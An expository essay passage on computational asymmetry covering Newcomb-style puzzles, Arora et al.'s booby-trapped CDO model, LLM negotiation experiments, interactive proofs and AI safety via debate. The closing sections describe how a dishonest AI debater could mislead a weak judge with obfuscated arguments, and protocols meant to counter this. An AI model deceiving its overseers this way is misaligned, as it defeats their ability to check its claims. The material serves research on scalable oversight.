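Drescher also devised two variants that make early commitment harder. In one, the agent gets nothing unless it outputs a full simulation of Omega before naming its choice. A defender of early commitment answered that the agent could commit to taking one box and then run the simulation, since Omega would only need to follow the agent as far as the commitment. Drescher objected that a proof-searching agent can't prove that any complete output is worth more than nothing until it has proved the simulation correct, so it has no reason to commit beforehand. The defender conceded that the algorithm would have to treat parts of its output as separate choices,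 and that this might be difficult.

In Drescher's other variant, the description of the problem is encrypted and the simulation is the key, so the agent can't learn the rules without first working out the prediction. The agent could still resolve to ignore what it has worked out about Omega, but Drescher asked on what principle it would choose which conclusions to ignore. The defender had no good answer for this variant.

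### Whether the problem is fair

Some problems punish an agent for how it reasons. For example, no theory could do well if Omega paid only agents that choose the first option in alphabetical order because it comes first. Defenders of functional decision theory call a problem fair if the payoff depends only on the agent's decision, not on how the agent reached it. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition, since Omega responds only to what the agent will do. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* discusses whether Drescher's version is unfair because Omega can predict only agents with simple enough algorithms.

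The objection has some force. In the second case, an agent that took one box would find it empty if the proof of that choice were too long for Omega to find. But Omega predicts the UDT agent correctly, and the agent gets the same payoff as any other agent that provably takes both boxes.

Whether the problem counts as fair also depends on the formal definition used. One participant in the discussion had defined three essentially equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT, based on single-player games, programs with halting oracles and formulas about provability. Drescher's problem belongs to none of them. Another participant replied that it fits the framework of asymptotic decision theory, in which an agent faces a long series of such problems. In this framework, Omega is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as it computes. Omega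 and the agent can both see all the earlier rounds, so Omega eventually learns the agent's policy, whatever program produces it.

Leong suspected that a theory that did well on Drescher's problem would do worse on others. A puzzle from Dai shows how this could happen. Omega spends $10^{100}$ steps predicting which of a million boxes the agent will choose, and puts a million dollars in every box except that one. The agent has slightly more time than Omega had. An agent that always settles its choice early is easy to predict and gets nothing, while one that uses its extra steps to become unpredictable, or picks at random, almost certainly gets the million dollars.

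*Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* replies that an agent could first identify which kind of problem it faces and then use the theory that suits that kind. That would work for these two puzzles, whose rules are clear from the start, but not for Drescher's encrypted variant, where the agent has to simulate Omega before it can tell which theory to use.

An agent that faces the problem repeatedly can learn when to stop computing. Suppose that in each round Omega simulates the agent from its program and current memory. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs a program too long for Omega to simulate, in which case Omega may assume that the agent will take both boxes. An agent that experiments can discover that it gets the million by avoiding long programs and taking one box, and it will settle on doing so.

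This solution needs many rounds and an agent patient enough to give up $1,000 now for larger payoffs later. The agent must also be able to learn that running a program can itself change the outcome, which most models of learning don't allow for. If the agent knows which round is last, it may two-box in that round, then in the one before, and so on back to the first, as players do when they defect in the 100-round prisoner's dilemma.

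## Sellers who can compute more than their buyers

Alice wins the factoring game because multiplying two primes is easier than recovering them from their product. A seller can exploit the same kind of difference in a market. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes sellers who hide bad loans in a pattern that is fully public but that no real buyer has the computing power to find. The seller doesn't need a faster computer than the buyer's, because he creates the pattern and never has to search for it. The buyer's computing power determines how much the seller can gain from his private knowledge.

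### The lemons problem

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how information asymmetry can stop a market from working. Suppose a good used car is worth $1,000, but 20 per cent of used cars are "lemons", which look fine but are worth nothing. Buyers can't tell the two apart, so they will pay at most $800. An owner who knows that his car is good won't sell at that price. That leaves only lemons, so nobody buys. Trade can continue if owners of good cars value them at $200 less than buyers do, perhaps because they need the cash. Arora and colleagues call the difference needed for trade the lemon cost.

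Banks have the same problem when they sell mortgages, because they know more about the borrowers than investors do. One remedy is a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), which pools many loans and divides the income into layers called tranches. The magazine version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* gives the example of 100 mortgages that each pay $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults. The bank sells the senior tranche, which receives the first $80 million, and keeps the junior tranche, which receives the rest.

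If the default rate is 15 per cent instead of 10, the whole pool is worth $5 million less on average. If borrowers default independently, the senior tranche loses only about $150,000 of its expected value, so the bank's private information poses little risk to the tranche's buyer. Peter DeMarzo proved in 2005 that a seller with a single pool does best by selling a CDO of this kind, and that the lemon cost then approaches zero as the pool grows.

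### Hiding the bad loans

A large bank sells many CDOs, so it can choose which loans go into which one. In the model of Arora and colleagues, the seller has $N$ classes of similar loans, grouped by features such as region and credit score. Each loan in a good class has an even chance of defaulting, and every loan in a lemon class defaults. The seller knows which classes are lemons, but buyers know only that the number of lemon classes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $2n$. The seller makes $M$ products, each of which pools $D$ loans from different classes. The simplest product, a binary CDO, pays a fixed sum unless the number of defaults exceeds a threshold.

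In a pool of 10,000 loans with a threshold of 5,300 defaults, about 5,000 loans will default if there are no lemons, with a standard deviation of 50, so the product practically always pays. If 900 of the loans are lemons, the average rises to 5,450 defaults and the product almost always fails, although 91 per cent of the pool is sound. Arora and colleagues compare this to an election with many voters, which a fairly small bloc can swing by voting the same way.

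The seller gains most by concentrating the lemons in a small group of products, with just enough in each to make it fail. If the lemons were spread evenly over all the products, they would do little harm to any of them. Arora and colleagues call the small group a booby trap. Buyers who don't notice it pay the price of a sound portfolio for one that is worth less.

Buyers can see the contents of every pool and draw them as a graph, with a dot for each class, a dot for each product, and a line wherever a product contains a loan from a class. In an honest portfolio, the lines are random. A booby trap appears as a dense subgraph, which is a set of classes and a set of products with many more lines between them than chance would produce. Such a cluster almost never arises by accident, so a buyer who could rule one out would know the portfolio was safe without knowing which classes were lemons.

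A buyer with unlimited computing power can find the lemons by checking every possible set of classes. With 1,000 classes and 20 lemons, there are about $3 \times 10^{41}$ sets to check. Arora and colleagues assume that no polynomial-time method can distinguish a random graph from one with a suitably planted cluster.

### What the trap costs

The lemon cost of a portfolio is the amount by which its expected payout falls when $2n$ classes are lemons and the seller has placed them to his own advantage. For binary CDOs, leaving out constant factors, it is

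$$n\cdot\frac{N}{M\sqrt{D}} \ \text{ without a trap, and } \ n\sqrt{\frac{N}{M}} \ \text{ with one.}$$

The second formula gives the loss as the number of products in a trap that known search methods would miss, about $n\sqrt{M/N}$, times the value of each product, roughly $N/M$.

Suppose there are a million classes, 250,000 products with 10,000 loans each, and $n = 5{,}000$. One unit in the table is what a class would pay if none of its borrowers defaulted. In a tranched CDO, unlike a binary one, defaults above the threshold reduce the payout instead of cancelling it.

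| Form of sale | Lemon cost, buyer who can rule out a trap | Lemon cost, buyer who can't |
|---|---|---|
| Loans sold without CDOs | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Binary CDOs | 200 | 10,000 |
| Tranched CDOs | 2 | 100 |

Binary CDOs were supposed to reduce the cost of the lemons problem, but they double it for a buyer with limited computing power. Tranched CDOs, which are more common, still help that buyer a great deal, though less than they would help a buyer with unlimited computing power. Arora and colleagues argue that tranched products often behave like binary ones in practice, because even a small loss can lead to a downgrade and a sudden fall in price.

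These numbers depend heavily on the missing constants. Arora and colleagues expect most of the effects to be significant once the quantities reach the thousands. But their assumption requires $(md^2/n)^2$ to be much smaller than $MD^2/N$, where $m$ is the number of trapped products and $d$ the number of lemons in each. If each trapped product contains 900 lemons, at most about 30 products can be trapped, and they would cost the buyer about 60 units instead of 10,000. This is only a rough check, because the assumption is about growth rates and sets no exact limit. It suggests that the trap could cost more than selling the loans without CDOs only if there were well over a thousand classes for every product.

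Buyers who know that they can't find a trap will offer less, so sellers, including honest ones, bear the loss. Arora and colleagues work through an example in which the seller values a dollar's worth of loans at 90 cents in cash, and a tenth of the classes are lemons. His loss, as a share of what the portfolio would be worth without lemons, is 6.23 per cent if he sells the loans directly. With many CDOs, it is 2.34 per cent if buyers can rule out a trap and 8.54 per cent if they can't. Selling nothing would cost him 9 per cent. The two CDO figures depend on ranges of possible payouts that Arora and colleagues chose for illustration.

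### How secure the hardness assumption is

A proof that P differs from NP wouldn't establish the assumption, because it would show only that some graphs are hard to search. The buyer's graph is random with a planted cluster, and might be easier. *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, describes the buyer's problem as NP-complete, but Boaz Barak, one of Arora's co-authors, explains in the comments that the paper makes a stronger assumption. Barak and two others had already proposed a cipher based on a similar assumption, which gave this one some standing in cryptography. Arora and colleagues note that quantum computers, which would make factoring easy, don't seem to help find the cluster.

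Most of the later evidence is about low-degree tests, which include counting lines, triangles and other small patterns in the graph. According to the low-degree conjecture, when these tests fail on a problem of this type, so does every polynomial-time method. *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (2025) uses the conjecture to show that sufficiently dense clusters have a hard range, in which they can be detected with unlimited computation but not in polynomial time. *Low-degree lower bounds via almost orthonormal bases* (2025) summarises where low-degree tests fail for clusters smaller and larger than the square root of the graph's size. The traps of Arora and colleagues are larger than the square root, but their graphs have two kinds of dots, and these results are about graphs with only one kind.

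The conjecture is now in doubt. *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026) cites another 2026 paper, *The polynomial-time low-degree conjecture is false*. Disproving the general conjecture weakens one of the main reasons for believing that there is no fast way to find dense subgraphs, though it doesn't produce one.

### Objections to the model

The seller's trap depends on both his private knowledge and the buyer's limited computing power. A seller who didn't know which classes were lemons couldn't concentrate them, and a buyer with unlimited computing power would be nearly safe even from a seller who knew. Real sellers may not need the trap, because real markets are less open than the model. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Goldman Sachs had let an investor help choose the mortgages for a product called Abacus while betting against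 it. The buyers, who didn't know this, lost almost $1 billion. A faster computer wouldn't have protected them from this ordinary information asymmetry.

In the comments on the Princeton post, a reader named Keith Irwin objected that the paper doesn't include a calculation of how long it would take to check any existing set of CDOs, and that an approximate price might be good enough for buyers. The paper's argument covers approximate prices too, because if no efficient method can tell a trapped portfolio from an honest one, any efficient estimate must be about the same for both, and so wrong for at least one. The objection about real markets is harder to answer, and Barak conceded that he and his coauthors hadn't studied actual derivatives in detail. He replied that more realistic models should make pricing harder, and that buyers in practice only run simulations, which would miss traps that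 better algorithms could find. This is plausible, but in that case the seller would be protected by the buyers' habits, which the buyers could change.

A seller who puts enough lemons into a few CDOs can make their losses exceed what the junior tranches absorb. Another reader argued that it doesn't matter where the lemons are because the holder of a junior tranche always takes the first losses, but that is true only within one CDO. The danger grows when a seller pools CDOs into a CDO-squared. If the CDO-squared's threshold lies between the number of failures expected with and without a trap, the trap can wipe out almost the whole payout.

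In the simplest model, buyers can prove the fraud once the loans have defaulted, because the classes in which every loan failed must be the lemons. Arora and colleagues also consider a version in which default rates range from 20 to 80 per cent in good classes and from 50 to 80 per cent in lemon classes, so half of the good classes look like lemons. Finding the fraud then seems hard even after the defaults, though they prove this only for a modified version of the model and under a further assumption.

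### Contracts that resist tampering

The trap works because the payout depends on a total, which a modest number of lemons can push past the threshold. In an earlier version of the paper, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2009) outline two contracts that use other rules. One pays according to whether the number of defaults is odd or even. A single loan with a 50% chance of defaulting makes the two outcomes equally likely, so lemons have no effect unless they fill the pool. But under this rule an extra default could raise the payout, and a seller who could influence the last loan to be settled would control the result.

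Their other contract groups the loans in threes and takes the majority result of each group, then groups those results in threes, and so on. With 6,561 loans, this takes eight rounds, and a seller needs 256 lemons to determine the outcome. If the contract simply added up the results of all the loans, a bloc of around 81 lemons, the square root of the number of loans, would have a noticeable effect. The larger bloc would be easier to detect after the loans had defaulted, so the contract could impose a penalty for it.

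*Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2010) keeps ordinary CDOs but restricts the seller's choice of graph. Checking that an arbitrary graph has no dense cluster appears to be hard, but mathematicians know how to build some graphs that provably have none. A regulator could require sellers to use one of these graphs, or a seller might use one to attract buyers. Buyers would then only have to confirm that the seller had followed the published design. The seller could still decide which loan went in which position.

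Zuckerman uses expander graphs, in which any small set of loans is connected to almost as many different products as possible. Suppose each loan is in 20 products, and any small set of loans reaches at least 19 different products per loan. His theorem then caps the seller's gain from rearranging the lemons at a tenth of the simplest upper bound. The theorem covers every tranche and allows for loans that tend to default together, as they do in a recession. It doesn't remove the cost of the lemons themselves, and it works only if each loan is in fairly few products.

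Zuckerman also considers simpler ways to keep the seller from choosing the arrangement. The seller could shuffle the loans using a scrambled version of the current time, but he could try many different times and keep the most profitable result. Using the digits of π would leave him less choice, but nobody has proved that they would give a safe arrangement. Arora and colleagues point out that random numbers from a trusted public authority would avoid both problems.

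### Language models that bargain with each other

Unequal buyers and sellers can also be computer programs. Since 2025, researchers have let language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, haggle on behalf of people. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) paired nine models in every combination, including each with itself. They used 50 products, such as cars, electronics and houses, and gave the buyer five different budgets, for a total of 20,250 negotiations. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost.

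The seller's model affected the price much more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. As a seller, GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5. OpenAI's o3 was best at negotiating price in both roles, but it wasn't the most profitable seller because it closed fewer deals than average.

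These models differ in their training as well as in how much they compute, so the results don't show how much computing power alone helps. Zhu and colleagues came closest to isolating its effect by using six versions of one model, Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Larger versions got better deals both as buyers and as sellers. A larger version does more arithmetic for each word it writes, but it can also retain more from its training. Training can matter even when size is fixed. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 20-billion-parameter model on dialogues that people preferred gave more robust results than methods based on reasoning alone.

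Poor bargaining can also leave both sides worse off. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares language models with a benchmark that updates its estimates by the rules of probability. The models reached agreement at least 98 per cent of the time but took about three rounds, while the benchmark took one or two. After accounting for losses from delay, the models realised about 66 per cent of the possible gains from trade, compared with at least 93 per cent for the benchmark.

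Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents with real people's belongings. The company interviewed 69 of its employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, gave each a $100 budget, and let its Claude models trade for them without further instructions. It ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The four runs produced 782 deals, and the employees actually exchanged the goods from one of the all-Opus runs.

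In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same human buyer and seller both times. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once Anthropic adjusted for the higher prices that those sellers asked.

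The people represented by Haiku didn't seem to notice that they got worse deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. The volunteers were also trading with colleagues and had little reason to suspect a bad deal, unlike the buyers in the derivatives model, who lower their offers because they know what they can't check.

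None of these experiments gave two copies of the same model different amounts of computing time. The price differences therefore measure the advantage of having a better model, and only part of that advantage may come from computation. A test of computation alone could let one copy reason for longer before each offer and give both copies the same training, instructions and private facts.

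## How a weak verifier can check a powerful prover

An honest seller in the derivatives model would gain by proving to buyers that his portfolio contains no booby trap, but the obvious proof, which covers every possible cluster of loans, is far too long to read. A much shorter proof can exist if the buyer may ask questions and toss coins. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have worked out what such questioning can achieve. They call the party making the claim the prover and the party checking it the verifier.

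### Proof by questioning

Suppose a prover claims that 3 is not a square modulo 7, meaning that no whole number has a square that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The verifier secretly picks a number $z$ from 1 to 6 and tosses a coin. On heads it sends the prover the remainder of $z^2$, and on tails the remainder of $3z^2$. The prover must say how the coin fell. Since $z^2$ always leaves 1, 2 or 4 and $3z^2$ leaves 3, 5 or 6, a prover that can recognise squares never makes a mistake.

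Suppose the prover falsely claims that 2 is not a square modulo 7. Both $z^2$ and $2z^2$ leave remainders of 1, 2 and 4 equally often, so the number the prover receives is independent of the coin flip. The prover can only guess, however powerful its computer is, and its chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

With a modulus of 7, the verifier could simply list the squares. The method becomes useful when the modulus is the product of two large unknown primes, because nobody knows a fast general way to recognise squares in that case. The example comes from Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, who also gave the general definition. The verifier runs in polynomial time and has its own random coins, while the prover may have any amount of computing power. The protocol must meet two conditions:

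- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with a probability close to 1.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier with more than a very small probability, whatever it does.

By repeating the protocol, the verifier can make both kinds of error, accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one, as rare as it likes. Soundness holds no matter how much computing power a cheating prover has, so the verifier needs to trust only its own coin flips.

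### The sum-check protocol

*Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) presents a technique that lets a prover convince a verifier of the value of a very long sum. Most of the power of interactive proofs comes from this technique.

In this example, all arithmetic is modulo 97. The prover claims that the values of the polynomial $g(x,y) = xy + x$, with $x$ and $y$ each equal to 0 or 1, add up to 3. The four values are 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the claim is true, but the verifier wants to check it without adding them up.

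The prover sums over $y$ alone, leaving $x$ as a variable, and sends the resulting polynomial, $3X$. If the claim is true, the polynomial's values at $X=0$ and $X=1$ must add up to 3, and the verifier checks that $0 + 3 = 3$. This check isn't enough, because $X + 1$ would also pass. So the verifier picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 5, and asks the prover to justify that the polynomial's value at $X=5$ is 15.

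The prover now has to show that $g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 15$. It sends $g(5,Y)$, which is $5Y + 5$. The verifier checks that $5 + 10 = 15$ and picks another random number, say $Y = 7$, where this polynomial equals 40. No variables are left, so the verifier computes $g(5,7) = 35 + 5 = 40$ itself and accepts.

A prover that claimed a total of 4 might proceed like this:

| | Honest prover | Lying prover |
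|---|---|---|
| Claimed total | 3 | 4 |
| First polynomial | $3X$ | $4X$ |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Its value at $X = 5$ | 15 | 20 |
| Second polynomial | $5Y + 5$ | $10Y + 5$ |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 10 = 15 | 5 + 15 = 20 |
| Its value at $Y = 7$ | 40 | 75 |
| $g(5,7)$ | 40 | 40 |

The lying prover passes every check until the last. It can't send $3X$, because that doesn't add up to the total it claimed, and the verifier accepts only straight lines, so it must send a different line. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so at most one of the 97 possible choices of $X$ would make the prover's claim true. If the verifier picks any other $X$, the prover must defend a false value in the next round, where again at most one choice of $Y$ would make the claim true. A false claim therefore survives with probability at most 2/97, or about 2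 per cent.

The verifier must keep its choices secret until the prover has answered. If the prover knew that $X$ would be 5, it could send $46X + 76$. Modulo 97, this line's values at 0 and 1 add up to the false total of 4, but its value at 5 is the true one, 15. The prover could then answer honestly for the rest of the protocol.

For two variables, the sum-check protocol takes more work than adding four numbers. It saves work when there are many variables, because each new variable doubles the number of terms but adds only one round. With 100 variables, the sum has about $10^{30}$ terms, and the verifier needs 100 rounds. a16z crypto's *The Sum-check Protocol* explains that the verifier replaces the whole sum with a single evaluation at a random point.

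The method also works for polynomials of higher degree, because two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points. With $n$ variables and a prime modulus $p$, a false claim passes the check with probability at most $nd/p$. For 100 variables and degree 3, this bound exceeds 1 when the modulus is 97, so it gives no guarantee, but a 32-digit prime brings it below $10^{-28}$.

Logical formulas can become polynomials too. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not $x$" becomes $1-x$, "$x$ and $y$" becomes $xy$, and "$x$ or $y$" becomes $x + y - xy$. Adding up the polynomial's values over all combinations of 0 and 1 counts the combinations that make the formula true. A prover can show that a formula has no solution by proving that this count is 0. To show that a formula has a solution, the prover can present one, but nobody knows how to write a short conventional proof that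 an arbitrary formula has none.

### How far the method reaches

For several years, researchers had reason to doubt that interactive proofs could do this. In 1987 Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle, a black box that computers can consult for answers to questions of a certain kind, for which interactive proofs fail on some claims that no solution exists. *Lecture Notes 22*, a set of university course notes, dates the result of Lund and colleagues to 13 December 1989. Thirteen days later, Adi Shamir extended it to everything that a machine can compute with a polynomial amount of memory.

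*IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) proves that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE. To include all of PSPACE, Shamir had to handle claims that alternate between "there is" and "for every", such as "White has a move such that for every reply White has another move" and so on to a win. Turning these claims directly into polynomials makes the degrees grow too fast, so he found a way to keep them low.

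The limit in the other direction is easier to show. A machine with polynomial memory can go through all possible conversations one at a time and calculate the best chance any prover has of convincing the verifier. So a single prover with more power than this can't convince the verifier of anything more.

A polynomial-time verifier with a strong enough prover can find out which player can force a win from any given position on a large Hex board, even though the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE. If PSPACE is larger than P, as nearly all specialists believe, no polynomial-time verifier could solve it alone for every position.

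A seller with unlimited computing power could also prove to an ordinary buyer that a portfolio contains no dense cluster of loans. The buyer wouldn't learn from the proof how to search the next portfolio. Although the buyer could check the proof, a real bank couldn't produce it, because the honest seller would have to compute sums with an astronomical number of terms.

### Provers with ordinary computers

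In the protocols of Lund and colleagues and of Shamir, an honest prover takes more than polynomial time even to prove results that anyone could compute in polynomial time. In *Delegating Computation* (2017, first presented in 2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum give a protocol for a prover with a realistic computer. The protocol is meant for someone who sends work to an untrusted machine, such as the organisers of the online search for Mersenne primes. A volunteer could falsely report that a range of numbers contains none, and the organisers want to catch this without repeating the search.

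The protocol treats the computation as a circuit of logic gates arranged in layers, with the input at the bottom and the answer at the top. A polynomial for each layer encodes the values of its gates. The prover starts with a claim about the top layer. Each gate depends on two gates in the layer below, so a value of one layer's polynomial is a sum over gates in that lower layer. The sum-check protocol reduces a claim about one point in a layer to claims about two points in the layer below, and a further step combines these into one claim. At the bottom, the verifier checks the last claim against the input, which it already has.

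The verifier's work depends mainly on the input's length $n$ and the number of layers in the circuit. Judging by the growth rates and ignoring constant factors, a circuit with a trillion gates in 100 layers would need thousands of short exchanges instead of a trillion steps. If the number of layers grows only as a power of $\log n$, the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in nearly linear time, $n$ times a power of $\log n$. If the circuit follows a simple enough pattern, the verifier doesn't have to read it.

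This protocol works well for computations that can be split among many processors. If each step has to wait for the one before, there are about as many layers as steps, and the verifier saves no work. Soundness holds however much computing power a cheating prover has, so limiting the honest prover to realistic computing power doesn't make the verifier easier to fool.

Verifiers can save more work by accepting a weaker guarantee. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a line of research, begun by Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali, on protocols for checking any claim in NP very efficiently. These protocols are already in wide use, but they are sound only against cheating provers that run in polynomial time. A verifier using one assumes that the prover isn't too powerful, as Alice does in the factoring game.

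### Being convinced without understanding

A prover can make a verifier certain that a formula has no solution without the verifier learning why. In some protocols, the prover deliberately reveals only that the claim is true. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, gives a simple example based on colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. Finding such a colouring is as hard as any problem in NP.

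Suppose the prover claims to have coloured a map with 100 borders, using three colours, so that no neighbouring countries match. It swaps the three colours at random throughout the map, then writes each country's colour on a card and seals it in an envelope. The verifier picks a border at random and opens the envelopes of the countries on either side. If the colours differ, the prover reshuffles the colours and seals new envelopes for the next round. If the prover has no valid colouring, at least one border must fail, so the verifier has at least a 1 per cent chance of catching it each round. A cheating prover would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

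In every round the verifier sees only two different colours chosen at random, which it could have picked itself. This is the idea behind Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's definition of zero knowledge. A protocol is zero-knowledge if the verifier, once told that the claim is true, could generate in polynomial time everything it sees in the conversation, or something it can't tell apart from that. They treat knowledge as a gain in what one can compute, so the prover should reveal nothing that would help the verifier "compute anything much faster than before".

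The definition must also cover a verifier that breaks the rules. In the protocol for squares, the verifier could send 42 instead of a number made from $z$, and would learn from the prover's reply whether 42 is a square. Nobody knows how to determine that in polynomial time for a large modulus with unknown factors, so the verifier may have gained knowledge. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a different protocol for squares that is zero-knowledge.

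Goldreich and colleagues proved that every claim in NP has a zero-knowledge proof if secure encryption exists. The coded messages that replace the envelopes work like those in the coded version of matching pennies. A verifier with exponential time could decode the messages, but it could also find a colouring without help.

Blum (1986), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, applies the idea to mathematics. Someone who has proved a theorem could convince a rival that it is true, and that she has a proof, without revealing any of the proof. The rival couldn't publish the proof or use its method on another problem. He also couldn't convince a colleague by showing her a record of the conversation, because he could have made it up.

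A verifier can therefore know that an answer is right without being able to find it or explain it. An explanation meant to teach has the opposite aim to a zero-knowledge proof, since it should leave the listener able to compute more. The definition of knowledge used for zero-knowledge proofs is also coarse, because it ignores anything the verifier could have computed in polynomial time. A hint that saves a student a year of work may therefore count as no knowledge.

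### Two provers before a weak judge

Another way to check a powerful prover is to have a second one look for its mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems give answers and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing the other's errors.

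To see what debate could achieve in principle, "AI Safety via Debate" replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time program and assumes that both debaters play perfectly. The judge alone can answer questions in P. With one debater who offers a solution to check, it can answer questions in NP. With two debaters who take a polynomial number of turns, it can answer any question in PSPACE. Such a question can be written as "is there a move for Alice such that for every reply by Bob...", and the debaters' turns follow this form directly, so the judge doesn't need the polynomials or coin tosses used in interactive proofs.

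Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when in fact there are 25. Asked to split her count between the two halves of the range, she says 15 are below 50 and 11 are above. The true numbers are 15 and 10, so her opponent, Bob, picks the upper half, and Alice must divide her 11 between two smaller ranges. After about seven rounds, she is left claiming that a single composite number, perhaps 91, is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and test whether 91 is prime. A debate over the number of primes with up to 100 digits would take 333 rounds.

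In an interactive proof, the verifier picks at random which part of the claim to test. In a debate the opponent picks, and Bob can pick well only if he can count primes too. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in any given setting is an empirical question, and they describe their complexity results only as analogies. In their one small experiment, two programs debated an image of a handwritten digit by revealing pixels to a simple judge. When the judge saw six pixels, the debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

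The theorem also requires an honest debater who can do an exponential amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial amount, even against a dishonest debater who uses exponentially more. However, the debaters must write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge, so they can no longer save work by expanding only the disputed part.

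### Arguments whose flaw is hard to find

Debates that expand only the disputed part can fail even if both debaters are equally strong. Suppose $N$ is the product of two large primes and Alice claims that $N$ is prime. Both debaters can quickly test that $N$ is composite, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the numbers between 1 and $N$ into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor $N$ to find it. Whichever range he chooses, Alice divides it again, and he will almost certainly end up at a number that isn't a factor.

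A judge could settle this case by running the test, but most arguments have no such test. Beth Barnes called this difficulty the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. She and Paul Christiano had been running debates between people, mostly on physics questions that *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes as simple but counterintuitive. The problem arose in those debates without anyone designing it, which suggests that it isn't confined to number theory.

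*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by dropping the requirement that Bob find the flaw. Alice still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob only estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right about the direction and loses in proportion to it if she is wrong. The debate then moves to that subclaim, and in the last round a human judge decides whether the subclaim is true.

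Suppose Alice has ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that one is false without identifying it, giving each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true and the main claim no chance. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she makes nothing on average. She therefore no longer benefits from an argument whose flaw neither debater can find.

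The general theorem shows that for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who can limit her winnings using only somewhat more computing power than she has. That extra power includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each round. The factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so the result is practical only if Alice must split her claims into very few parts. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing him requires the true answers, which in general take exponential time to compute, so in practice training would have to find him another way.

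An honest Alice has a harder task than before, because Bob can express a little doubt about everything. She can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims barely change the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, flaws in a few of them leave the majority intact. A mathematical proof is less stable because an error in any one step can make it fail. If Alice's only arguments for a true claim are unstable, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, and suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims as formal proofs that a computer checks.

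An earlier version of their own work had a flaw that was hard to see. Its main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three other researchers found and repaired the error, and became co-authors.

### Questions that have no formula

In the last step of the sum-check protocol, the verifier computes $g(5,7)$, although $x$ and $y$ originally stood for choices between 0 and 1. It can do this because it has a formula for $g$. Suppose instead that $g$ is a lawyer's verdict on a contract, where $x$ is 1 if the contract limits liability and 0 if it doesn't, and $y$ is 1 if it names a court and 0 if it doesn't. The lawyer can judge all four versions of the contract, but she can't give a verdict for $x = 5$ because no version corresponds to that value.

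A source of answers with no known formula, such as the lawyer, is an oracle like the one Fortnow and Sipser used to show a limit of interactive proofs. Debate still works with an oracle because the judge only asks the oracle ordinary questions. Chen and colleagues point out that debate needs other assumptions, including that the two AI systems have equal abilities and that one is truthful. They ask whether a single prover could be enough.

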